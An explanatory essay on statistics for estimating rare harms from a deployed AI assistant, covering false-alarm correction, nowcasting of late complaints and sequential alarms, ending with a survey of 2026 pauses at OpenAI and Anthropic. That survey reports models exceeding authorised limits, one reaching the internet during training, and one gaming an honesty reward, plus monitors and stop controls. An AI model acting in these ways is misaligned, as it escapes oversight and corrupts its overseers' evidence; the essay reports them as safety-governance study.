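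Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the general formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Harbour this gives (0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), which is 0.0004 ÷ 0.799, or 0.05%. The result depends heavily on the specificity.

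| Specificity | False alarms in the sample | Corrected rate | Unsafe conversations across the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 100 | 0.11% | 113,000 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 0.05% | 50,000 |
| 99.86% | 280 | 0% | 0 |
| 99.8% | 400 | −0.08% | No meaningful figure |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity more than doubles the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 0.057% or 0.044%. In the last row, the raw rate is lower than the supposed false-alarm rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula then gives a negative number, which can't be a rate. A company that gets a negative result has probably misjudged its classifier or used too small a sample.

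The same problem arises in services already running. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes a daily estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate. Harbour's false-alarm rate is about 70% of its measured rate, so the company would have to apply the correction under this rule.

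For common problems, the correction makes little difference. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to detect security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them, and the corrected figure was 26.5%, even though the classifier's specificity was only 94.2%.

The company also has to find out what the specificity is. Staff can read a set of safe conversations and count how many the classifier flags. In a set of 10,000 they would expect ten false alarms if the specificity is 99.9% and five if it is 99.95%. Chance alone could easily produce either number in both cases. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes this source of error:

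variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the raw rate, n the number of conversations in the sample and θ the corrected rate. The specificity is q₀ and the sensitivity is q₁, and people have checked m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe conversations to estimate them. An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.96 times the square root of the variance below the corrected rate to the same distance above it. (Lee and colleagues' full version also adjusts for small counts, which would shift the limits a little.)

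If staff have checked 10,000 safe conversations and 500 unsafe ones, Harbour's interval runs from 0 to 0.13%, or from no unsafe conversations to 130,000. About 93% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the classifier's specificity, so running the classifier on millions more conversations would barely narrow the interval. Checking 100,000 safe conversations would narrow it to between 0.02% and 0.08%, and would take about 1,700 hours at a minute each.

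Having staff read the 280 flagged conversations takes much less work. If they confirm 80, the false alarms can be excluded and the calculation no longer requires the specificity. The interval narrows to roughly 0.04% to 0.06%, provided that the sensitivity is 80%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports that mention pregnancy, avoids the problem in a related way. It applies the correction only to reports that an earlier search had selected, where the condition is about a thousand times more common than in the full set.

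Sensitivity is then hard to estimate. The 199,720 unflagged conversations contain about 20 unsafe ones, so someone who read 10,000 of them would expect to find only one. The company could test the classifier on complaints instead, but users mostly report obvious failures, so it would probably overestimate the sensitivity and publish a rate that is too low.

Statisticians disagree about which correction to use. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour a family of methods called prediction-powered inference. The simplest version takes the classifier's raw rate and subtracts the average gap between the classifier's labels and people's labels on a smaller set that both have labelled. Chen and colleagues prove that this version has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when samples are large. Lee and colleagues reply that such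 methods can be biased when the smaller set differs from real traffic.

Harbour's case supports Lee and colleagues. A random set of 10,000 conversations would contain only about five unsafe ones, so staff would probably build a set that is half unsafe. On that set the classifier flags about 40% and people label 50% as unsafe, a gap of ten points. Correcting for that gap would put Harbour's rate at about 10%, when the true rate is 0.05%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works because it uses sensitivity and specificity separately, and neither depends on how many unsafe conversations the set contains. It does assume that both are the same on the labelled set as in Harbour's actual conversations.

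The correction cannot make up for a poor classifier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one. With a sensitivity of 20%, Harbour's company would divide by 0.199, which multiplies any error in the numerator by about five.

Pinterest gets more information from the same number of labels by sampling content more often when another model rates it as risky, then giving those items proportionally less weight. Harbour's company could sample conversations that mention a medicine at ten times the usual rate and count each as a tenth. At Pinterest this raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. The estimate stays unbiased even if the risk model is inaccurate. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the risk scores in a simulation, the interval became 63% wider but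 the average estimate barely moved.

### What a count of zero allows

Staff also read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations to look for a rarer failure, in which Harbour reveals one user's private details to another. They find no cases, but as with a test before release, this doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample solves

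(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 clean conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 conversations over the quarter.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. If staff had found one leak, the company would have had to report a failure, but the upper limit would have risen only from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000. To show that leaks happen less than once in a million conversations, staff would need to check three million conversations without finding a leak.

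The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real use. Developers often test agents by running the same scenarios many times. If 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and each scenario nearly always turns out the same way, the runs provide little more evidence than 100 independent conversations would. The upper limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The 95% confidence level also applies only to a single test planned in advance, and it weakens if staff check the results every week and stop when they like them.

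The rule also assumes that whoever checks the conversations would notice a failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If Harbour's company had used a judge that reliably caught 20% of leaks, the upper limit would be five times higher, at 15 in 10,000. *Catching One in Five* also argues that a rate of zero from such a judge sets no limit unless people check independently. This is right whenever nobody has measured the judge on the failure in question, because a judge that never recognises leaks will report zero however many there are.

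### Estimating reports that haven't arrived

The company's second figure, the number of confirmed incidents, relies mostly on complaints. By 30 September it has confirmed 18 incidents from July conversations, 14 from August and 10 from September. The apparent fall of almost half could be due to timing, because people have had up to three months to complain about July conversations and only a few weeks to complain about September ones.

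Epidemiologists also have incomplete counts of recent disease cases, because some cases are reported late. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) arrange the counts in a "reporting triangle", with one row for each period in which events happened and one column for each length of reporting delay.

| Month of conversation | Reported in the same month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later | Total so far | Share complete | Estimated final total |
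|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 8 | 6 | 4 | | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| August | 8 | 6 | | | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| September | 10 | | | | 10 | 40% | 25 |

The blank cells are for reports that users have not made yet. Filling them in is called nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete data. The company first calculates how quickly reports usually arrive. Of 60 incidents from April to June, users reported 24 in the same month, 18 a month later, 12 two months later and 6 three months later. So 40% of reports arrive by the end of the month of the incident, 70% by the end of the next month and 90% by the end of the month after that. The company then estimates the total for each incomplete month by dividing its count so far by the share of reports that should have arrived: 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20, 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 and 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25.

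The estimated total for the quarter is 65 incidents, compared with 42 on record. The estimate for September is higher than for July, but mainly because use of Harbour grew. If people held 30 million conversations in July, 33 million in August and 37 million in September, the estimated rates are 0.67, 0.61 and 0.68 incidents per million conversations, which is roughly flat. Using only the incidents on record, the rate would seem to have more than halved, from 0.60 in July to 0.27 in September.

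September's estimate is the least certain because it depends on only ten reports, and two more would have raised it from 25 to 30. If nobody had complained yet, simple division would give zero even if complaints were on the way, so Johnson and colleagues use a slightly more complex version for such cases. They measure the uncertainty by repeating the calculation for past dates, using only the data available then, and comparing each estimate with the final count. Harbour's company could do this for the end of May or June. Johnson and colleagues tested the method on German COVID-19 admissions and British norovirus data, and it improved on the unadjusted counts every time. They note that most health agencies still publish the raw figures or leave out the most recent ones.

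Nowcasting relies on people reporting at about the same speed as before. McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*. Using US data on flu-like illness, they simulated faster reporting in the weeks when many people were ill, as might happen when an outbreak is in the news. Their model had performed well on the original data, but its relative error roughly quadrupled on the simulated data, and an older method did worse.

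They also found that a sudden jump in first reports can cause a model to overestimate cases. In 1998, the number of dengue cases that Puerto Rico recorded in the same week they began changed by an average of fewer than three a week for ten weeks, then rose by 16 in one week in August. The model substantially overestimated the true number of cases and corrected the estimate a week later. The same thing happened in August 2010.

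Harbour's company could cause such a problem itself. Suppose it adds a "report a problem" button on 1 September, and 60% of complaints now arrive within the month. The ten September reports would then imply 17 incidents, not 25, and the rate would really have fallen. A newspaper story about dosing errors would also make users complain sooner, and might prompt complaints from some who would otherwise have stayed silent.

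One response is to estimate the delays from only the latest data, which reflect the new habits. But McGough and colleagues found that their dengue model's error was about twelve times larger when it used the previous five weeks of data instead of two years. Windows of 12 weeks or more worked nearly as well as two years. With about 20 incidents a month, Harbour's company has too little data to detect a new pattern quickly. It would do better to publish both September estimates, 17 and 25, and explain that the choice between them depends on the button.

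A nowcast also covers only the cases that people will eventually report. The user with the tax penalty complained in July about a conversation in March, a month later than the triangle allows for, and people who never complain don't appear in it at all. If only one in ten harmed users complains, the 65 incidents represent 650.

### Publishing a revision

By 31 December the missing reports have come in, and the company has paid for the larger check of its classifier. It publishes a second edition with the old figures next to the new ones.

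| Evidence up to | Conversations with an unsafe dose | Incidents, July to September | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 0.05% (0 to 0.13%) | 65 estimated (50 to 85), 42 reported | First edition |
| 31 December | 0.11% (0.09% to 0.14%) | 58 reported | Staff checked 100,000 safe conversations and found that specificity was 99.95%; the new button had speeded up complaints |

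The first figure has more than doubled and the second has fallen, but both are within the first edition's intervals. A reader who had seen only "0.05%" might suspect that Harbour had become more dangerous or that the company had hidden something. The last column contains the answer to both suspicions.

The company also has to recalculate earlier quarters. If it leaves the April-to-June rate calculated with the old specificity, the next chart will show a jump that comes entirely from the new calculation. Pinterest does this routinely. It records which version of the policy, the instructions and the model produced each label, and relabels old content when a policy changes. When a rate rises sharply, staff first rerun the labelling on the same items, and experts check the ones that influenced the result most. They do this because false alarms push up the rate of a rare violation, so a sudden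 rise is quite likely to be an error.

METR's time horizon estimates measure ability rather than harm, but they are a good example of open revision. METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On 3 March 2026, it corrected a mistake in the fitting. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a penalty in the software had made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

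A 20% error is small next to METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, but it can still distort a trend. This mistake tended to raise the estimates for strong models and lower them for weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page, has a dated list of changes and offers the underlying data and code. The entry for the correction is a single line with no numbers. METR published a longer explanation 17 days later, comparing old and new values for all models. In it, METR also tried other reasonable choices in case there were more mistakes. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, a much bigger change than the correction had made.

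METR handled new evidence separately from the mistake. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already re-estimated the figures in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170, and METR still provides the older series on the web page. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In May, METR added a notice that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Companies could treat their revised risk ratings the same way, although a rate is easier to check than a rating because outsiders can repeat the arithmetic.

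### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The company says it wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, reviewed them with outside clinicians and measured how often the signs appeared in real use. It also measured how often the model replied badly, before and after an update to GPT-5.

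| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in bad replies in automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |
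| Fall in bad replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

(The falls in automated tests follow from the scores OpenAI gives. In the tests on suicide and self-harm, for example, good replies rose from 77% to 91%, so bad ones fell from 23% to 9%.)

A small percentage of a large service's users is still a lot of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied that figure by 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 people. The article described them as turning to the chatbot for mental health help, which OpenAI had not estimated. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

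OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change estimates of such rare events. It says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But in the post, OpenAI doesn't give a sample size, error rates or intervals for these estimates, or say whether it corrected them for false alarms.

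Without those numbers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far off the estimates might be. Suppose the 0.07% is a raw rate and the detector finds 80% of real cases. The true figure is then about 600,000 people a week if the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of other users, and about 200,000 if it wrongly flags 0.05%.

Estimates of the share of users affected are especially sensitive to occasional false alarms. If a million users each send 50 messages a week, and a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, it will produce about 500 false alarms, nearly all of them for different people. OpenAI's percentages would imply 5,000 flagged messages and 700 flagged users in such a group. The false alarms would make up only a tenth of the flagged messages, but they could account for 500 of the 700 users if a single flag is enough to count a user. OpenAI may well require more than one flag, and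 publishing its rule would show whether it does.

Adding the three shares would count some people twice, because they show more than one kind of sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. A weekly share also doesn't give the number of people affected over a quarter, because some users will appear in several weeks.

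More than 170 clinicians took part in the work, and some of them compared over 1,800 replies from different models. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. This agreement rate matters for interpreting the falls in bad replies, because the correction formulas treat human judgement as the truth. If two clinicians disagree about a quarter of replies, part of any measured error rate depends on which clinician the company asked. The agreement rate is weak evidence of how well OpenAI detects people in distress, since it covers only the grading of replies.

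OpenAI reports these reductions without giving the starting rates. A 65% drop in real use could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The test results can't supply those rates, because both the post and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* state that the company deliberately chose difficult cases and that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use. For psychosis and mania, the tests also showed a considerably larger improvement than real use did.

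OpenAI calls the shares its "current best estimates" and says they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable. It could make them comparable by running the old and new methods on the same week of conversations and publishing both results. If the old method gave 0.15% for that week and the new one gave 0.10%, readers could tell that a later figure of 0.12% from the new method was a rise, not a fall from 0.15%.

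Other researchers also rely on these figures. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's 0.15% to estimate how many conversations sought support. If OpenAI lowered it to 0.10%, their 2025 estimate would fall from 12 million to 8 million. Their finding that such conversations had tripled in a year would not change, because they used the same share for both years.

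## When is an interim finding strong enough to act on?

Harbour's company published its corrected figures in December, too late to help anyone who had asked about a medicine in August. The company has to decide how to act while its figures are provisional. Staff will probably check them many times before they are final, and each extra check gives them another chance to mistake random variation for a real finding.

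Suppose the company gives web browsing to a random half of its users. Every week for five weeks, staff compare how often Harbour recommends an unsafe dose in the two halves. They use the common 5% test, which counts a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If browsing has no effect, a single test at the end has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. If staff test every week and stop at the first positive result, the chance is about 14%. (Five unrelated tests would give 23%, but each week's test reuses the earlier weeks' data.)

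Testing the data ten times at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Klim McPherson calculated this for clinical trials in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also showed that a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5%. Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives 26.1% for an online experiment with a test after every observation. A company that kept testing at the 5% level forever would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

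### Sharing out the false alarms

Trial statisticians deal with this by dividing the 5% among the planned looks. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should have the same threshold. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the threshold should start out extremely strict and relax as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, a result counts as positive if its p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large) is below these values:

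| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.13% |

Both rules keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. If the p-value for browsing were 1% every week, Pocock's rule would stop the experiment in week one and O'Brien and Fleming's in week four. The drawback of Pocock's rule is that a final p-value of 3% would not count as significant. Trials designed to show a benefit often use the O'Brien–Fleming rule, because early results vary widely and stopping early tends to exaggerate the benefit.

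The two rules assume that staff fix the number and spacing of looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this requirement in 1983 with a method called alpha spending. The company decides beforehand how much of the 5% false-positive allowance it may use by the time each share of the planned data has arrived. By the halfway point, it may use 0.56% on a schedule resembling O'Brien and Fleming's, or 3.1% on one resembling Pocock's. If a newspaper reports a dosing error, staff can add a look and calculate its threshold from the allowance they have left. They shouldn't add one in response to a nearly positive result, because that would weaken the guarantee.

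Alpha spending still needs a planned end. A trial might enrol 3,000 patients and finish, but Harbour's conversations continue indefinitely, so the company would have to set a fixed test period for each new feature.

### Rare harms and slow decline

Vaccine safety surveillance is a closer match for a deployed AI system, because millions of people already use the product and the harms are rare. US researchers have used a method that Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. At each look, they compare the number of cases so far, c, with the number they would expect if the vaccine were harmless, E. When c is larger than E, they calculate

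score = (E − c) + c × ln(c ÷ E)

and raise an alarm if the score passes a limit that already allows for continuous checking.

Suppose Harbour's usual rate is 0.3 incidents per million conversations. In the first month after an update, 33 million conversations should lead to about 10 incidents, of which users will have reported 40%, or 4, by the end of the month. If the company plans to watch until the expected number of reports reaches 10, the alarm limit for the score is about 3.5. Ten reports in the first month would give a score of 3.2, so it would take eleven, with a score of 4.1, to raise an alarm. A single 5% test would have raised one at nine. The expected number has to allow for the reporting delay, because comparing the reports so far with all 10 incidents would make the update look safe for weeks.

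By early 2008, weekly analyses of this kind in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health providers, had detected extra seizures in toddlers after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The government's advisers stopped favoring the combined vaccine over separate injections while researchers were still studying the signal. The later study found about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 doses.

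Detecting gradual decline requires a different tool, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which comes from factory quality control. For example, staff might ask Harbour the same 1,000 tax questions every week, of which it usually gets 40 wrong. To detect a rise to about 46, they keep a running total. Each week they add the number of wrong answers minus 43, the midpoint between 40 and 46, and reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative. They raise an alarm when the total passes 31.

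Over eight weeks Harbour gets 44, 47, 45, 49, 46, 50, 48 and 47 wrong. The running total of errors above 43 a week is 1, 5, 7, 13, 16, 23, 28 and 32, which triggers the alarm in week eight. No single week looks alarming, since even an unchanged Harbour would get 50 or more wrong about one week in 16. With these settings, a false alarm should occur once in several hundred weeks.

### Checks that remain valid at every look

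Newer methods let a company check its results as often as it likes, without deciding in advance when to stop. One kind, called an e-process, keeps a running score of the evidence. Suppose the company will tolerate wrong answers in up to 5% of tax conversations and fears that an update has raised the rate to 7%. The score starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 1.4 (7 ÷ 5), and each correct one multiplies it by about 0.98 (93 ÷ 95). If the true rate is 5% or lower, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often staff look at it. If the true rate is 7%, the score reaches 20 after about 800 checked answers on average.

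A confidence sequence gives a range for the rate itself, and the range stays valid at every look. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies one to the rate at which a model's replies to a prompt break a rule. After n replies, the range extends on either side of the observed rate by

√( ln(2 × log₂(2n) ÷ δ) ÷ 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. At 10,000 replies this is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the same kind of range with a single planned look. Sampling stops once the whole range lies above or below the tolerated rate.

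The formula requires many checked answers when harms are rare because it assumes that results vary as much as coin tosses do. Harbour's staff would need about 8,000 checked answers to show that 7% exceeds 5%, ten times as many as with the e-process. They would need more than nine million to show that an unsafe-dose rate of 0.11% exceeds 0.05%. The interval from the printed formula is also slightly too narrow to hold indefinitely when the true rate is near one half, and a standard version is nearly a fifth wider at 10,000 replies. Live conversations are also less uniform than repeated replies to one prompt.

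Other recent work mostly makes the case for such monitoring. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the question after deployment should be "Has the system's behavior changed?" and calls for sequential alarms to answer it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that Prinster and colleagues published in 2025 for detecting shifts in deployed AI, and a related method that responds only to shifts that make performance worse. If more teenagers signed up to Harbour but its answers stayed as good, the related method should not raise an alarm. The same paper notes that researchers have yet to apply these methods to the evidence used in AI governance. Companies could use the mathematics now, but they would be among the first to test how well it works on real harm reports.

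### Why a harm signal needs less proof

Statisticians can control how often a test gives a false alarm, but they can't decide how often is acceptable. That depends on what each mistake costs. If acting on a wrong finding costs A, and waiting when the finding is right costs W, the company should act when the probability that the finding is right exceeds A ÷ (A + W). Here are some invented costs for Harbour:

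| Action | Cost of acting if the finding is wrong | Cost of waiting a month if it is right | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a warning to replies about doses | €20,000 | €200,000 | 9% |
| Switch off replies about doses | €200,000 | €500,000 | 29% |
| Withdraw Harbour | €5 million | €500,000 | 91% |
| Announce that the new version is safer | €2 million | €50,000 | 98% |

The last row is a claim of benefit. If the claim is wrong, users may trust bad advice, whereas a month's delay would do little harm. The withdrawal row shows that signs of harm don't always justify drastic action, especially when a less disruptive step would prevent the same harm.

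The probability in the last column is not a p-value. Suppose one update in ten makes dosing advice worse, and a 5% test detects 80% of those updates. Out of 1,000 updates, the test would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 45, so about 64% of its alarms would be real. A looser 20% test would detect about 94 of the 100 bad updates but wrongly flag 180 good ones, so only about 34% of its alarms would be real. That is enough to justify switching off replies about doses temporarily, but far from enough to justify withdrawing Harbour.

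Trial designers often do the same, requiring stronger evidence to stop a trial early for benefit than for harm. But if false alarms kept leading Harbour to switch off its dosing advice, some users would turn to worse sources and staff would start to ignore the alarms.

### Why an update restarts the evidence

All these methods assume that staff are monitoring a single system. If the company replaces the model, staff have to restart the count, because combining the new model's failures with the old model's long clean record could hide a new fault.

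Frequent updates make this difficult. If Harbour changes every two weeks, each version handles about 16 million conversations and eventually causes about five incidents. Users may have reported one or two of them by the time the next version replaces it, so the company might never get enough reports on any one version to trigger an alarm. If it tested each of the year's 26 versions separately at the 5% level, it would have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm even if every version were equally safe.

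OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives one way to decide which changes matter. OpenAI reassesses a model when a significant deployment change, such as a major new feature, means the existing reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. A small update also needs a new assessment if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. This rule suits capability tests better than harm rates, because a small update can worsen dosing advice without making the model more capable.

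Harbour's company could keep a random 5% of users on the old version for a month to compare the two versions over the same period. It can also undo a bad update, as OpenAI did with one for GPT-4o in 2025, and evidence about the old version then becomes relevant again.

### Who should look at the data

In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee, usually a few clinicians and at least one statistician, judges the interim results in private. Before seeing any results, the committee agrees on a charter with the sponsor that sets when it will meet and which boundaries it will use. An outside statistician gives the committee the results for each treatment group, which the sponsor and the doctors don't see. The committee then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor makes the final decision but would need a very good reason to ignore advice to stop.

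In 1989, researchers stopped part of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial on the advice of its monitoring committee. Two of the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, as doctors had hoped, but more patients died on them. The published count was 63 deaths, compared with 26 on placebo. If the committee had looked only at the early signal, irregular heartbeats, it would have recommended continuing.

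An AI equivalent of a clinical trial's monitoring committee would need harm and exposure figures for each version, taken from the company's logs by someone other than the team that built the system. It would also need thresholds agreed before release, and members whose income doesn't depend on the launch. Trial committees may meet every few months, but an agent can do damage within hours. A committee for agents would therefore have to leave the first response to automatic rules and judge afterwards whether work should resume. The committee should also be able to publish its advice if the company rejects it.

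OpenAI's existing structure differs from this because its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, consists of company leaders. Senior management can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The four outside assessors who signed agreements in November come closer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The article describes access and public reports but mentions no role for the assessors in deciding whether a run should stop.

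### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work several times in 2026 because of findings about their own models. The table compares these decisions with the rules the companies had already published.

| Decision | Reason | Rule stated beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs that can execute code or reach the internet, July | The Hugging Face break-in | None cited |
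| OpenAI slows work on its Astra model, 7 August | Signs of critical cyber capability | Yes, in the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run until 28 August | The break-in and the Astra finding | None for the break-in |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | A model reached the internet during training | Only for the activity that set off the alert |
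| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet safety standards | A safety review, with no pass mark given |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and some training environments, summer | Models acted outside their limits in tests | None cited |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | A new, higher internal standard | No, the standard was new |

The clearest case is OpenAI's Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. For a model with critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI let some Astra work continue if it met the new security requirements. Whether that counts as halting depends on when OpenAI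 finished specifying those requirements, which it wrote itself. According to the framework, OpenAI also expected to update it before any model reached this level, but eleven days after the warning about Astra, the company was still promising that revision.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before a company has suitable safeguards. Most of the summer's findings were about behaviour, and the framework was much vaguer about that. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it promises to check the information and review the safeguards, but not to pause.

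The two-week pause therefore rested on judgement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety", a standard that is hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI also set the conditions for resuming while the pause was under way. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

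OpenAI created one precise trigger in August, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The cost table suggests placing the burden of proof this way for a severe harm, since pausing one run does little damage and an escaped agent may do much more. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

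The September escape was the first well-documented test of this arrangement. The alert rule can explain why OpenAI stopped that run, but the wider pause went beyond that rule. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, but only once someone has decided to stop it. If the control fails, it blocks requests from the most advanced research models until staff restore it.

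OpenAI is now trying to require evidence of safety before work goes ahead, so that work can be stopped even without a finding of harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to document its safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that every stage, from research to public release, requires a safety review. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. Reuters had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI hasn't said how often a model may exceed its limits and still pass, so outsiders can't tell whether a later version passes because the model improved or because the standard changed.

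Anthropic's summer pauses also followed incidents, with no stated trigger. The company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It let outside testing resume once it had drawn up conditions for its partners, including sealed test environments by default and monitors that end a run when a model goes beyond its permitted targets. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand. In mid-August, Axios reported, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. That is consistent with the summer pauses, which applied to particular tests and training tasks rather than whole models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company had dropped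 an earlier general commitment to pause.

In two earlier episodes, Anthropic acted before any outside harm had come to light. In February it noticed a model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could cheat on. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

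*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing about the November delay that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay was not a response to an incident. Wanting a higher standard is a good reason to wait, but a company that sets its own standard can also lower it.

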